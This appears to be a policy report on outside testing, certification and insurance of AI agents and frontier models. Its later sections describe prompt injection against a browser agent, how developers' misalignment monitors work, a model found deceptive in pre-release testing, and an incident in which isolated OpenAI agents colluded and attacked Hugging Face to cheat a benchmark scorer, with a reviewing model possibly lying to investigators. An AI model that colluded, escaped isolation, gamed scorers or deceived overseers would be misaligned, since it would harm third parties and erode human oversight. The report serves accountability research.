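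Gujarat's regulator could also impose its lottery on every eligible plant, but a frontier developer with no legal duty to take part could withdraw if it was assigned an evaluator it disliked.

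## What surveys and public records show about AI companies

Until somebody runs trials like these on AI companies, most of the evidence about their choices will come from the companies themselves. Researchers compare what a company publishes with a checklist and sometimes send it a questionnaire. They can find out that a company has announced an outside test this way, but confirming that a company has never had one is much harder.

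### What the makers of AI agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. Twelve were chat assistants that can use tools, five controlled a web browser or a device, and thirteen were platforms for automating office work. To be included, an agent had to be general-purpose, which would exclude an accounting company's payment agent, for example. It also had to be available to the public and have either a large following or a large or prominent developer.

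Seven of the researchers filled in the entries from websites, documentation, demonstrations and papers, and another researcher reviewed each entry. They did not test the agents. They wrote "None" when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "None found" when they found no public information. They then gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

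Staufer and colleagues found documented outside safety testing for three agents: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information about outside testing for 23 others. But 25 of the 30 agents came with at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Four of the five exceptions were Chinese, and they note that Chinese companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

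The contrast most likely exists because buyers ask for compliance standards but rarely for safety tests. A purchasing department that routinely asks for a SOC 2 report probably has no standard question about whether an agent will obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page. Supply may matter too, since many accounting firms can produce a SOC 2 report and few organisations can test an agent well. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

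It also can't show that 23 agents went untested. A company may have commissioned a test under a contract that keeps the results private. The researchers also counted only tests of the agent itself, not tests of the model it runs on. Still, the lack of published results is some evidence that an agent has no favourable test. A company that advertises its SOC 2 report online would probably mention a favourable safety test there too, but could easily leave out an unfavourable one.

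Outsiders sometimes test a product without being asked. Staufer and colleagues found no documented outside testing of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which carries out tasks with almost no supervision. Security researchers examined it anyway in 2025, after it was already in use, and found that a malicious web page could secretly give it commands.

The index also has a clear example of a company using another firm's safeguard. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, protects its Breeze agents with Purple Llama, a free set of safety tools from Meta. The agents run only on OpenAI's models, so Meta's tools are guarding OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's product. Theory suggests that free software that helps its first user from the first day should spread most easily. HubSpot also hired a firm to try to break into the system but published neither the methods nor the results, so outsiders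 can't tell how much the safeguards catch.

In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with AI agents. Many smaller companies will build their agents on platforms like HubSpot's, which generally offer safeguards as optional extras and leave customers to set them up. Hosting companies, by contrast, spread HTTPS by setting it up for their customers. The index covers suppliers, so it doesn't show how many of the platforms' customers switch the safeguards on.

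### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so the scores cover the first year and a half of the commitments.

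The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. This average is slightly inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images.

One promise was to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Wang and colleagues scored each company on whether it offered bounties or prizes for this and whether its existing bounty programme covered AI systems. The average score was 34.4%, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero, which implies that only three met both conditions.

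A missing announcement is stronger evidence that a company has no bounty than it is of a missing practice in the agent index, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Eleven companies also scored zero on the promise to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. That silence is weaker evidence, since a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences.

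Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or another official channel for reporting vulnerabilities by the end of 2025. Companies may have become more welcoming, but the two studies covered different companies, and the second included channels that pay nothing.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum publishes technical advice on this kind of work, which may have helped, but the gap could also have other causes. Companies earned one of the 30 points largely by being members, because the forum shares information about risks, but that point is worth only about three percentage points. The members also include some of the richest companies in the world, and six of the first seven companies to sign the commitments later became members. The first version of the commitments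 applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, which these companies were the most likely to build. Wang and colleagues say that some of the promises seem inappropriate for companies that mostly do not develop models.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. The researchers had no comparable scores from before 2023, and a company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway.

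### Newer scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on how much they reveal about their models. IBM got 95 points out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a top one. Similarly, publicity in the spam experiment changed the behaviour of only the worst offenders.

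Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies' average score on a transparency index was 40, significantly lower than the year before. The index had added questions and companies, so part of the decline may come from a harder test.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers that sell to businesses were considerably more open than the rest, and earned about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models. This supports the idea that business customers ask questions that consumers do not. But the business-focused group contained only four companies, and IBM's very high score could account for much of the difference.

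The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a broader scorecard, in which seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to early June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are judgements, because each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect the scoring. One of the 37 items is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

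The experts' comments are more useful here than the grades. The experts found that several developers let outsiders run tests before a release, but almost none let an independent party check their own safety evaluations. Outside testers may find flaws that a developer missed, but someone has to check the developer's own evaluations to determine whether its published safety claims are sound.

The same report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it with a durable one.

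This retreat does not fit well with the prediction that voluntary commitments weaken when the threat of regulation fades. The federal government had rescinded its 2023 order on AI, but American states and the European Union were tightening their rules, and the same four companies were publishing fuller safety documents as the deadlines approached. Competition explains the retreat better. Some of the companies now say that whether they pause may depend on what their rivals do, as it would for companies in Bova's model of a race. Publishing a longer safety document puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than pausing does.

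### What developers say when asked

The institute also emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had taken part before. The companies knew that experts would grade their answers and that the institute would publish them, so they had good reason to present themselves well.

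One question was whether the company had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities or tendencies before release. "Independent" meant having no financial or governance ties to the company. Z.ai said no and the other four said yes.

Answers to a follow-up question showed that some of the original answers did not meet this definition. OpenAI had named METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with the British and American government institutes, but it listed only METR and the two institutes as having no financial ties to it. METR had not directly evaluated GPT-5.5, the model in question, because it was short of capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer project. The two government institutes were therefore the only organisations on OpenAI's list of financially independent evaluators that had evaluated the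 model directly.

Google DeepMind said it pays its testers regardless of what they conclude. A tester may still be lenient in the hope of more work, as in Gujarat. Meta's list included Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025. If the survey had asked only whether outsiders tested the model, these arrangements would have looked the same.

The survey also listed five levels of access, from the ordinary product up to direct access to the model's internals. OpenAI had given testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and Google DeepMind had switched off the relevant safety filters. No published answer reported access at the two deepest levels, where an evaluator can retrain the model or examine its workings directly. Only two companies reported the longest period of continuous access an evaluator had been given. Both chose "more than two weeks"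 over the options for more than three or more than five weeks.

Developers also keep considerable control over what the public learns. OpenAI requires evaluators to get approval before they publish anything from before release, but they are free to publish tests they run later on the public product. METR published a report after OpenAI's review and said the review had not changed its conclusions. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a similar review. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary and decides the final wording. No company promised in advance to publish an outsider's report without cuts.

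OpenAI also said that its outside tests had finished only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. This delay doesn't harm customers, but a system could do damage inside the company before any outsider has finished testing it. OpenAI's safeguard during that period is a monitor it built itself, which uses an advanced model to review the work of its internal coding agents. Like Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, it fits the prediction that frontier developers will build most of their own monitoring.

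### Why developers limit outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the developers' side, describes outside testing as a complement to a company's own work rather than a replacement, because internal teams know their systems better. It also lists practical obstacles: few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and there are no technical standards, so two evaluators' results may be hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and may reveal secrets about how the developer built the model. An evaluator who needs a version with fewer safeguards also has to prevent others from getting access to it.

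The report lets the forum's members decide when to call in an outsider and how much to show. This is unsurprising, since the members are the companies that would be tested. But some of the obstacles are real. METR's lack of time for GPT-5.5 supports the complaint that evaluators are scarce. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that developers had no clear way to know which evaluators to trust on which subjects. Developers therefore face the same lemons problem, as buyers of evaluations.

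Security is the most serious of the stated reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. It lists seven ways outside access could go wrong. For example, a thief could copy the model or steal an evaluator's login, or an evaluator's access could stay open after the work ended.

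Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the second, the evaluator can also see how likely the model was to choose each word, or can retrain it on new examples. At the third, the evaluator can inspect everything, including the weights. Each step makes the evaluation more accurate but also makes a leak more damaging. They therefore propose giving evaluators only the access a particular test needs, for a limited time, and making developers and evaluators share responsibility for keeping that access secure.

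The project's severity ratings come from the experts' discussions, so they reflect what informed people fear, not how often evaluators have caused a leak. Google funded the project, but the paper also says that evaluators often lack the information they need, and that nobody has settled what counts as "sufficient access" under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that worries about leaks can easily choose a cautious interpretation.

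Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outsiders who test their products in good faith. The companies' terms of service often forbade such testing, for example by banning attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or being sued, and according to the brief, companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for a safe harbour. This would protect the researcher, unlike Ohio's safe harbour, which protects the company that holds the data.

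Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the Stanford HAI workshop that existing legal protections for researchers cover security testing but do not clearly extend to tests for problems such as discrimination or harmful answers. He also said that real examples of researchers being scared off would be very helpful in making the case, which suggests that advocates did not have many. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers who decide against a project rarely announce it.

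The evidence here also comes from a small group of researchers. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani both helped write the brief, the study of the White House commitments and the transparency index. The three works have consistent findings, but they aren't independent confirmations because they share these authors.

The developers' reasons and the researchers' complaints mostly concern different kinds of testing. Fear of theft is a good reason to keep outsiders away from a model's weights, but it hardly justifies stopping them from testing a public product, where they see only what customers see. If secrecy were the main concern, developers should have found it fairly easy to protect researchers who test public products. None of the seven had fully done so by early 2025, which suggests that other motives were also at work. According to the brief, companies fear exposing flaws in their products.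 The legal risk of learning about a fault would also discourage them from protecting researchers, and a company is unlikely to give either reason in public.

Developers do have one good argument against promising never to suspend researchers. A researcher who tries to get instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot sends much the same messages as a criminal who wants the weapon. A company that made the promise would have to work out who was a researcher, perhaps by asking researchers to register first. Unless somebody else kept the register, the company would again be choosing its own testers.

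## Case report: certified and insured AI agents

Most makers of AI agents publish no outside safety test, but a few now pay for one that leads to a certificate and sometimes to an insurance policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the certificate, AIUC-1, in July 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC started with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of the evaluator METR. Kvist wanted AIUC-1 to do for AI agents what SOC 2 did for business software, and he wanted insurance behind it so that somebody would lose money when a certified agent failed.

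### How an agent gets its certificate

The two founders explained the process in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview whose host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. AIUC first compares the agent with the standard, row by row, to see how much work the maker has left, then sets a price. The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing. For example, a company might need a plan for handling AI incidents, or a filter that checks the agent's answers against source documents.

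AIUC then attacks the agent with scenarios drawn from its database of real incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and from failures that researchers have produced in experiments. In the first round, some agents fail up to 25% of certain kinds of attack. The maker then adds or repairs safeguards and AIUC tests again. The failure rate often falls by 90%, which would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%.

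The improvement may also be smaller against attacks that are new to the agent. Labenz mentioned a study in which human attackers got past every defence they tried. Kvist answered that when to stop testing is a judgement call and depends on how much assurance buyers will pay for.

Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the report. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The quarterly tests should catch some of the backsliding that Verizon found between yearly payment-card audits, although a company can still prepare for a test it knows is coming.

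Some certified agents may be safer than others. Kvist said the standard relies heavily on disclosure, because a hospital and a shop will accept different risks. As with SOC 2, the buyer has to read the report to learn what the testing found.

The company that builds the agent pays AIUC a yearly fee, which Kvist confirmed ranges from five to six figures, depending mainly on the product. If the company also wants insurance, established insurers carry the risk. AIUC planned to act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf. Its pay would be tied to the insurers' profit.

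### Who has adopted it

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with an insurance policy based on the certificate. LRQA, a certification company looking for pilot clients, listed two more early adopters, the automation-software company UiPath and Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent called Fin. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents work for accounting firms, announced its certificate in May. In August, KPMG (2026) announced one for an agent of its own and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. The accounting-software company BlackLine followed on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

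That makes nine named adopters. The full number is probably higher, since a company can get certified without issuing a press release, and KPMG gave no total. Eight of the nine sell agents, while KPMG uses its agent internally.

Nobody has a reliable count of companies that sell agents. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that thousands claimed to, but that only about 130 actually did. AIUC-1 is still rare by either count, since eight certified companies would be about 6% of the smaller number and less than 1% of the larger one, and the market has grown since then.

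The number of certified companies understates how many agents the certificate reaches. Customers have built more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. But each customer can give its agent different instructions and connect it to different systems, so a test of the platform may miss a fault in a particular agent. The founders said they were experimenting with a second, narrower certificate for a single customer's deployment, such as one bank's support line.

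The supply of auditors is growing. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls. Buyers are showing interest too. AIUC's consortium, which advises on the standard, grew from more than 60 corporate security leaders in February to more than 250 in August. Joining does not commit a company to buying only certified agents.

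The biggest change may come from the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2. On 19 October 2026, it announced a joint offering with AIUC, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. It is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes.

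Ozment and Schechter recommend this kind of bundling for a technology with few users. Compliance standards such as SOC 2 are far more common among prominent agents than documented outside safety tests. If an auditor already examining a company's security can add AIUC-1 for a modest extra fee, many more companies may agree to it. If the extra testing still costs six figures, bundling will help much less.

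### Why companies adopted it

The published reasons come almost entirely from companies with something to sell, and the most common is customer demand. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, recommends it to companies whose customers or purchasing teams are pressing them to show how they govern AI. Fieldguide's customers are accounting firms that handle confidential client data, so they have good reason to ask how it governs AI. A named buyer that made the certificate a condition of a contract would be stronger evidence of demand.

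Insurance clearly mattered to ElevenLabs, since co-founder Mati Staniszewski presented the certificate and the cover together as reassurance for business customers. It may have mattered more as a sales argument than as protection. Labenz said he had asked Andrew Lee, whose company makes an agent called Tasklet, whether he would buy insurance. Lee had seen no serious misbehaviour from his agents but said yes, if only because he could show the policy to large customers. Tasklet sponsored the episode.

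Marketing is the easiest motive to see. ElevenLabs was the first company with the insurance, Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* mentions a badge companies can put in sales material, and LRQA offered its pilot clients a "first mover advantage".

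This publicity could help the certificate spread at first, because it rewards the first company in each category to adopt it even while few buyers recognise it, and AIUC does not have to pay for it. But the second company in each category gets less attention, so later growth will depend more on whether buyers ask for the certificate.

KPMG is an exception because it had no outside buyer to satisfy. Its agent interviews the firm's staff and turns their expertise into material colleagues can use, according to CFO Dive. KPMG's head of risk management said the firm wanted an independent test before putting its name behind the system. The firm may also have had commercial reasons, since it sells advice on AI and Dattani said the certification made possible "a broader assurance relationship". LRQA and KPMG list UiPath, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as adopters but don't explain why those companies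 joined.

### What the insurance covers

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC offered liability cover at its launch both to companies that sell agents and to their customers. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses from leaked data and from hallucinations, which are false statements that the agent presents as fact. InsurTech Insights refers only to "leading insurers" and gives no premium, limit or list of exclusions. Those details affect how useful the cover is to a buyer. For example, a policy that pays up to 1 million would reassure a small shop but do little for a bank that could lose 50 million.

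Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. AIUC's founders propose to use test results instead. If an agent leaks data in 2% of attacks, an insurer can combine that rate with what it already knows about the cost of a leak. The method suits failures that are common enough to appear in tests. KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, which revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities, a KPMG principal told CFO Dive. But an agent that fails once in 10,000 independent tests has a 91% chance of passing 900 in a row, and a 61% chance of passing 5,000. The tests are harsher than ordinary use, which makes a clean result more reassuring, but they provide little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

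Neither AIUC nor its partners mention a claim on the ElevenLabs policy or a company that failed to get a certificate. The lack of a reported claim is unsurprising because the policy is less than a year old. Failures would be hard to see because AIUC estimates the work before a company signs a contract and lets it repair faults between rounds, so a company that cannot pass may give up before it is refused. To judge how strict the standard is, buyers would need to know how many companies started the process and how many finished.

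Other insurers may soon compete for the same customers. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) profiles one possible competitor, a start-up called Harbor. Competition could make cover cheaper, but it could also reward the insurer that asks applicants the fewest questions, as it did in cyber insurance before ransomware became common.

### One company in several roles

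AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser calls the incentives these roles create the most consequential question about the scheme, and cites Zack Korman's argument that they produce a conflict of interest at every step. A company seeking a certificate also decides which of its products to certify, because the standard does not define "AI agent".

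The founders answer that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict. If certified agents cause large losses, the insurers' profits fall and so does AIUC's pay. Kvist contrasts this with credit-rating agencies, which he says had no direct financial stake in the bonds they rated.

An invented example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a careless company would pay AIUC 100,000 to certify its agent, and AIUC would earn another 50,000 from the company's insurance in a year without a large claim. The agent has a 20% chance of causing such a claim, which the insurers, not AIUC, would pay. AIUC can then expect to earn 140,000 before its own costs if it certifies the agent, and nothing if it refuses.

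But Kvist also said that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. Suppose AIUC's future is worth 10 million and one large claim carries a 10% risk of losing the insurers. Certifying the careless company then costs AIUC an expected 200,000, so AIUC does better to refuse. The founders' answer therefore depends on insurers being able to tell whether a loss came from careless certification or bad luck. Their answer is also much weaker when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, because then only AIUC's reputation suffers.

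In the interview, Kvist said AIUC helps companies choose and install safeguards after the first round of tests, and Dattani said its smallest customer needed hands-on help. This probably makes those agents safer, but it creates a further conflict of interest, because AIUC then tests and certifies safeguards it helped put in place. Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, argues in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. She was writing about evaluators of frontier developers, and she praises the AICPA's offering with AIUC, but her argument also applies to AIUC, which is her firm's partner.

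An outside body could reduce these conflicts by accrediting the auditors itself and having a second team repeat a sample of AIUC's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The AICPA is well placed to accredit the auditors, but it would need technical evaluators to repeat the tests.

AIUC has less reason to be strict about harms to the public. Kvist said the hardest debates were about societal risks, such as whether a product would help people carry out cyberattacks, because individual buyers worry less about them. AIUC included those risks anyway. But Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone, so a buyer should ask what testers did to check those controls.

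### When a larger company buys a monitoring tool

Companies that sell runtime monitors can stay independent, and some have raised money to do so. Geordie AI raised $30 million in May 2026, according to Fortune's *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’* (2026). Kontext, whose software controls what agents can do inside a company's systems, raised $4 million in September, according to Beinsure's *Kontext raises $4 mn for AI agent runtime security* (2026).

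Several others sold themselves to security companies in 2025. In April, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Protect AI, and in August, SentinelOne announced a deal to buy Prompt Security. In September, Check Point and F5 announced deals to buy Lakera and CalypsoAI, respectively. All four sellers made tools that protect AI systems or people's use of them.

A sale to a large security company can greatly increase a tool's reach, because the company can add the tool to products its customers already run. A start-up has to persuade each customer to trust a new supplier with its data. The tool also stays independent of the companies whose AI it checks. The main risk is that the new owner designs the tool to work best with its own products, which makes it harder for customers to switch. The owner may also spend more on the everyday threats its customers know than on rare failures.

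A sale to an AI developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests AI applications by attacking them. Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a company that uses it to test an agent running on an OpenAI model gets the model and the test from the same owner. For an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, Promptfoo is still an outside tool, but it belongs to one of Anthropic's competitors.

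Open-source code limits the damage from a sale, because customers can inspect the tests and run them on their own computers. They don't have that protection with a monitor that runs in its seller's cloud. A new owner could change what the monitor blocks, or gain access to records of how customers use rival models. Customers could write limits on both into their contracts before a sale. They could also keep a private set of planted failures and rerun it after the sale to check that the monitor still catches them.

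## Case report: frontier developers and their outside evaluators

None of the nine known holders of AIUC-1 is a frontier developer. Frontier developers instead give access to a few outside organisations, usually for one project at a time and on privately negotiated terms. These arrangements came under strain in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, and by December six companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors before the end of the year.

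### What evaluators see, and who pays them

Government institutes get some of the deepest access. In September 2025, OpenAI described how two institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a way of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without the usual refusals and let it read the reasoning of its safety-monitoring model. Taxpayers funded the testers' work, but the results became public mainly through OpenAI's own summary.

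Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who use them. In May 2025, Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive. OpenAI's list of financially independent evaluators included the government institutes but not Apollo.

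Besides testing models, METR reviews what companies say about their own risks. In 2025 it read a confidential version of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but publicly disagreed with parts of the argument. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved at all the major AI companies.

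The clearest results of this work were repairs to a product or its safeguards. None of it stopped a finished model from reaching the public. That could mean the models were safe enough, or that developers rarely give outsiders the time and authority to stop a release.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026 so that readers could tell a brief inspection from a thorough one. At level one, an auditor spends a limited time on specific systems and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level two, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less of it on trust and examines the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions. Levels three and four are for people who worry that the company might deceive its auditor. Level four would replace occasional visits with continuous checks designed to work even if the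 company tries to deceive the auditor.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Most current work falls at or below Level 1. The government institutes examined particular safeguards very closely, but a team that attacks a filter against biological misuse learns little about whether managers would delay a launch. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report came closer to Level 2 because it considered an argument about the whole company, though METR still relied on Anthropic for most of the facts.

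### Why developers build their own monitors

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the agent does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it can stop a conversation. It runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action, which avoids most of the delay, but it may detect a destructive command only after the agent has run it. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

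Anthropic uses a more ambitious method, in which its interpretability team studies the calculations inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining these calculations had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production. In principle, they could reveal an intention that the model never writes down, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

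An outside company would struggle to supply either monitor on the same terms. Reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself, which developers guard closely. An agent's written reasoning is also sensitive. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, to protect intellectual property. A company that limits excerpts this way is unlikely to send all of its agents' reasoning to a vendor every day.

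A developer's own assessment of its monitor will not convince a sceptic. Outsiders can add independent evidence by trying to defeat the monitor, as Apollo did with Anthropic's Claude Code monitor. A short test also exposes far fewer secrets than a permanent connection to outside software. Developers can therefore build monitors in-house and still invite outsiders to test them.

Deployers may think they don't need an outside monitor if the model's developer has one. If the accounting company's payment agent ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's monitor would come from outside the accounting company, but it would not be independent of the model's developer.

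### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so they could cheat it.

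OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Outside evaluators mostly test models before a public release, and that testing would probably never have covered the prototype.

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. It also invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Platformer observed that no rule had required OpenAI to disclose so much and called the outsiders' access voluntary. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, while METR and Redwood published 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026).

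The terms of the investigation are unusually well documented. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would be effective.

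Those exclusions covered much of what a customer or regulator would want to know. An investigator could answer all seven questions accurately without learning whether the same thing might happen again.

Access was good in some ways. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems or question the prototype that had driven the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

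OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set. METR then took 100 random messages between the agents and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check a company's evidence, and other auditors could use the same method.

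METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It could not have spent the credits on salaries, so they gave it much less reason to please OpenAI than a fee of that size would have. The investigation still depended on OpenAI, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read and the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. OpenAI had to lift a safety filter that interfered with this work and raise the usage limit tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

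OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also commented on structure and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR adds in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

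This candid admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even when it isn't paid. METR needed OpenAI's consent to obtain evidence and to publish, and it will need consent again the next time something goes wrong. An air-crash investigator, by contrast, can demand evidence by law and publish without the airline's permission.

The investigation belongs at level one on Brundage and colleagues' scale, with some features of level two. The raw transcripts and the test of their completeness reduced the need to trust OpenAI. But the visit was short, the questions were narrow, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's decisions or safeguards. OpenAI says the investigation informed its own analysis, which is some evidence that the findings were useful, but it has not identified a decision that they changed.

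### A voluntary plan for reporting incidents

On 28 July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a similar approach. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. It came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company.

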